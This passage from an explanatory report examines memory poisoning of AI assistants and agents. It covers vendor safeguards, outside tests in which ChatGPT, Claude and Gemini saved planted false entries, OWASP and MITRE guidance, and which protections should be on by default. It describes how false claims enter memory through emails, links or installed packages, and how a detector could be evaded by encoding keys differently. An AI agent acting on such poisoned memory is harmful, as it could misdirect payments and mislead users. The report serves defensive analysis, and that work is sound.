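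Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. No user setting could have done this, because Anthropic's software assembles the prompt. The change gives a false memory less authority but doesn't prevent one from entering the store. A write gate might not have stopped this attack either, since an installed package can run its own code and may be able to edit the memory files directly.

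Amazon describes the most detailed controls for companies that build agents. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, AgentCore Memory can divide memory into namespaces, which are separate areas for each user or session. An access policy can block an agent's requests for areas it isn't permitted to use. The service also keeps an append-only history, in which it marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them.

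Customers have to add other protections themselves, including alarms for unusual access and a cryptographic signature on each record. AWS claims that checking signatures catches poisoning attempts before they influence decisions, but this works only if somebody alters a record after the software has signed it. If the agent saves a false claim from an email in the normal way, the software signs the claim and every later check succeeds.

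AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* ranks a customer's protections on five levels. At the lowest level, agents share unencrypted memory and nothing checks what they save. At the highest, the customer regularly simulates attacks and contains problems automatically. No level requires a trust label on each entry, so a customer could in principle reach the highest level while its agent still relied on a stranger's email to choose a bank account.

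Microsoft's advice on the promotional links it found, reported in Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*, puts most of the work on users. Microsoft tells them to check where AI links lead, delete memories they didn't intend to create, and ask for an explanation of unexpected recommendations.

### What outsiders have tested

| Product | Built-in protections | Outside tests |
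|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Source labels on answers, temporary chats, optional Lockdown Mode | Saved the false entry in 24 of 25 selected attacks on the live site |
| Claude | List of memory topics, incognito chats, notice of saves on sensitive subjects | Saved the false entry in 24 of 25 selected attacks on the live site |
| Claude Code | User memories kept out of the system prompt | Cisco's attack succeeded before this change |
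| Gemini | Notice of saves, label on answers, temporary chats | Saved the false entry in 16 of 25 selected attacks on the live site |
| Amazon's agent services | Namespaces, access policies, append-only history, optional filter and signatures | Unit 42's attack succeeded on Bedrock Agents with the filter off |
| OpenClaw | Readable memory files, source records | A version from early 2026 saved 34% of MPBench's false entries on average |

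The website tests used preselected attacks, so their results can't be used to rank the products. None of the tests in the table measured how much protection Lockdown Mode, Amazon's namespaces or OpenClaw's source records provide. The OpenClaw result also predates the documentation of those records.

AWS's guidance on memory doesn't include a rate at which Guardrails stops poisoned entries, and Anthropic gives none for its restriction on sensitive subjects. Customers can check that these controls exist, but can't tell from the vendors' documents how often they work.

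A short test before purchase would also miss some problems. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia told IT Pro that testing an assistant in one sitting reveals little about how it will behave after weeks of accumulated memory. Buyers would learn more by planting false entries, giving the agent several weeks of normal work, and checking how it acts and how well the platform can clean up.

### What the standards ask for

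The most detailed public guidance comes from OWASP, which published a list of ten major risks for AI agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning and includes the attack on Gemini's memory as an example.

Under ASI06's nine guidelines, which Velida quotes, builders should encrypt memory, restrict access to it, scan every new entry, keep users and tasks separate, and record sources. They should also let unverified entries expire, keep snapshots for rollback, and require human review of high-risk actions. Finally, they should require two safeguards, such as a provenance score and a tag confirming human verification, before an agent recalls a memory that could have serious effects.

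Another guideline, that builders should prevent an agent's own output from automatically entering trusted memory, conflicts with the way several agents learn. Hermes, for example, writes a skill after a task and reuses it later, which is close to what the guideline rules out. To comply, Hermes would have to keep each new skill out of trusted memory until someone checked it, which would slow its learning.

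All nine guidelines are mainly tasks for whoever builds or runs the agent. Users of a hosted assistant can imitate a few by hand, for example by deleting old entries, but they can't scan an entry before the assistant saves it or attach a source to it.

OWASP's Agent Memory Guard implements some of this guidance. Zorz reports that it can allow, edit, quarantine or block an entry, and restore an earlier snapshot of the memory. Someone has to place it between the agent and the memory store, so developers and self-hosters can use it, but ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude can't.

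The project's 92.5% detection rate comes from its own benchmark of 40 attacks, of which it caught 37. It raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples, but so few samples can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 20%. The attacks cover injected instructions, changes to protected fields, leaked secrets and abnormally large entries. A plausible false statement, such as a supplier's new address, fits none of these categories.

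Two of the three misses were access keys a few characters longer than the detector expected. The software has fixed rules that anyone can read, and the project has not yet tested it against attackers who use that knowledge. Such an attacker could get around a pattern for secret keys by encoding the key differently, but a ban on changing a protected field would still work.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Technique AML.T0080, defined in MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers saved memories and instructions that persist in a long conversation. Security teams can use it as a common name for the attack, as Microsoft did when it classified the promotional links.

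The copy of ATLAS at PromptRiskDB lists one defence against memory poisoning, "Memory Hardening". It involves external authentication and validation of memory updates, checks on recalled memories before the agent acts, monitoring, and a process for repairing poisoned memory. The 2025 edition of D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, had no entries linked to the technique.

OWASP and MITRE cannot compel companies to follow their advice, but a customer could make it binding by writing it into a contract. Government guidance is less specific. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised developers to limit the damage from prompt injection in general. In finance, a Financial Stability Board report asks firms for enhanced logging of agents, according to XSOC Corp's comments on the report. The Board brings together financial authorities from many countries, but its recommendations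 have no legal force.

The closest binding rule is probably Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article does not mention agent memory, and many personal assistants would not count as high-risk. After a delay agreed in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

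### Which protections should be on by default

Platforms have good reasons to leave some controls optional. Strict memory checks increase delays and running costs, according to NHI Mgmt Group, an industry group, which matters most in services that handle many requests. Lockdown Mode removes tools that many people use ChatGPT for. The systems that separate trusted instructions from outside data completed fewer ordinary tasks in tests.

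Users and deployers also have different needs. A company may want all its customer-support agents to share a store of product information, while a law firm may need a separate store for each client. AWS wants memory to be separate by default, but accepts sharing that the customer has deliberately designed and authorised.

The main weakness of optional controls is that they protect only people who know about them. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) says many users never look at their memory settings, though it gives no figure. People may also misjudge their risk. A setting for higher-risk users makes sense against spies or thieves who choose their targets, but the links Microsoft found could affect anyone who wanted a web page summarised.

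The person who chooses a setting may not be the one it harms. If a company stops requiring approval for new bank details and its agent pays an attacker, the supplier may wait months for its money. In a shared memory store, one employee's carelessness can affect the answers everyone else gets.

The security company Forcepoint proposes asking the user to confirm only some memory entries. Its design, as TechRadar describes it, records where each entry came from and gives it a risk score, which is higher if the entry tries to set future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar supplier or web address. If an entry contradicts an existing one, the software holds it for the user to confirm. Payment details and security contacts receive extra scrutiny whatever their source. This should interrupt the user far less than approving every entry, but the contradiction check would miss a false claim on a new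 subject.

Platforms have the strongest reason to turn a protection on by default when it takes none of the user's attention and they can't add it later. Recording the source of each entry meets both conditions. If a customer turns on optional source records after an attack, the entries already in the store will still have none. Keeping memory out of the system prompt also requires nothing from the user, but a platform can make that change at any time, as Anthropic did.

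A complete history is harder to justify as a default on privacy grounds, since people delete memories partly to stop the platform from keeping them. But in the Northgate example, the company discovers the false bank account after about 70 days, so a log with OpenAI's 30-day limit for deleted memories might no longer contain the evidence. A platform could keep the source, date and fingerprint of a deleted entry for longer without keeping its text. That would help an investigator trace a false claim to its source, but it would not be enough to restore a genuine entry deleted by mistake.
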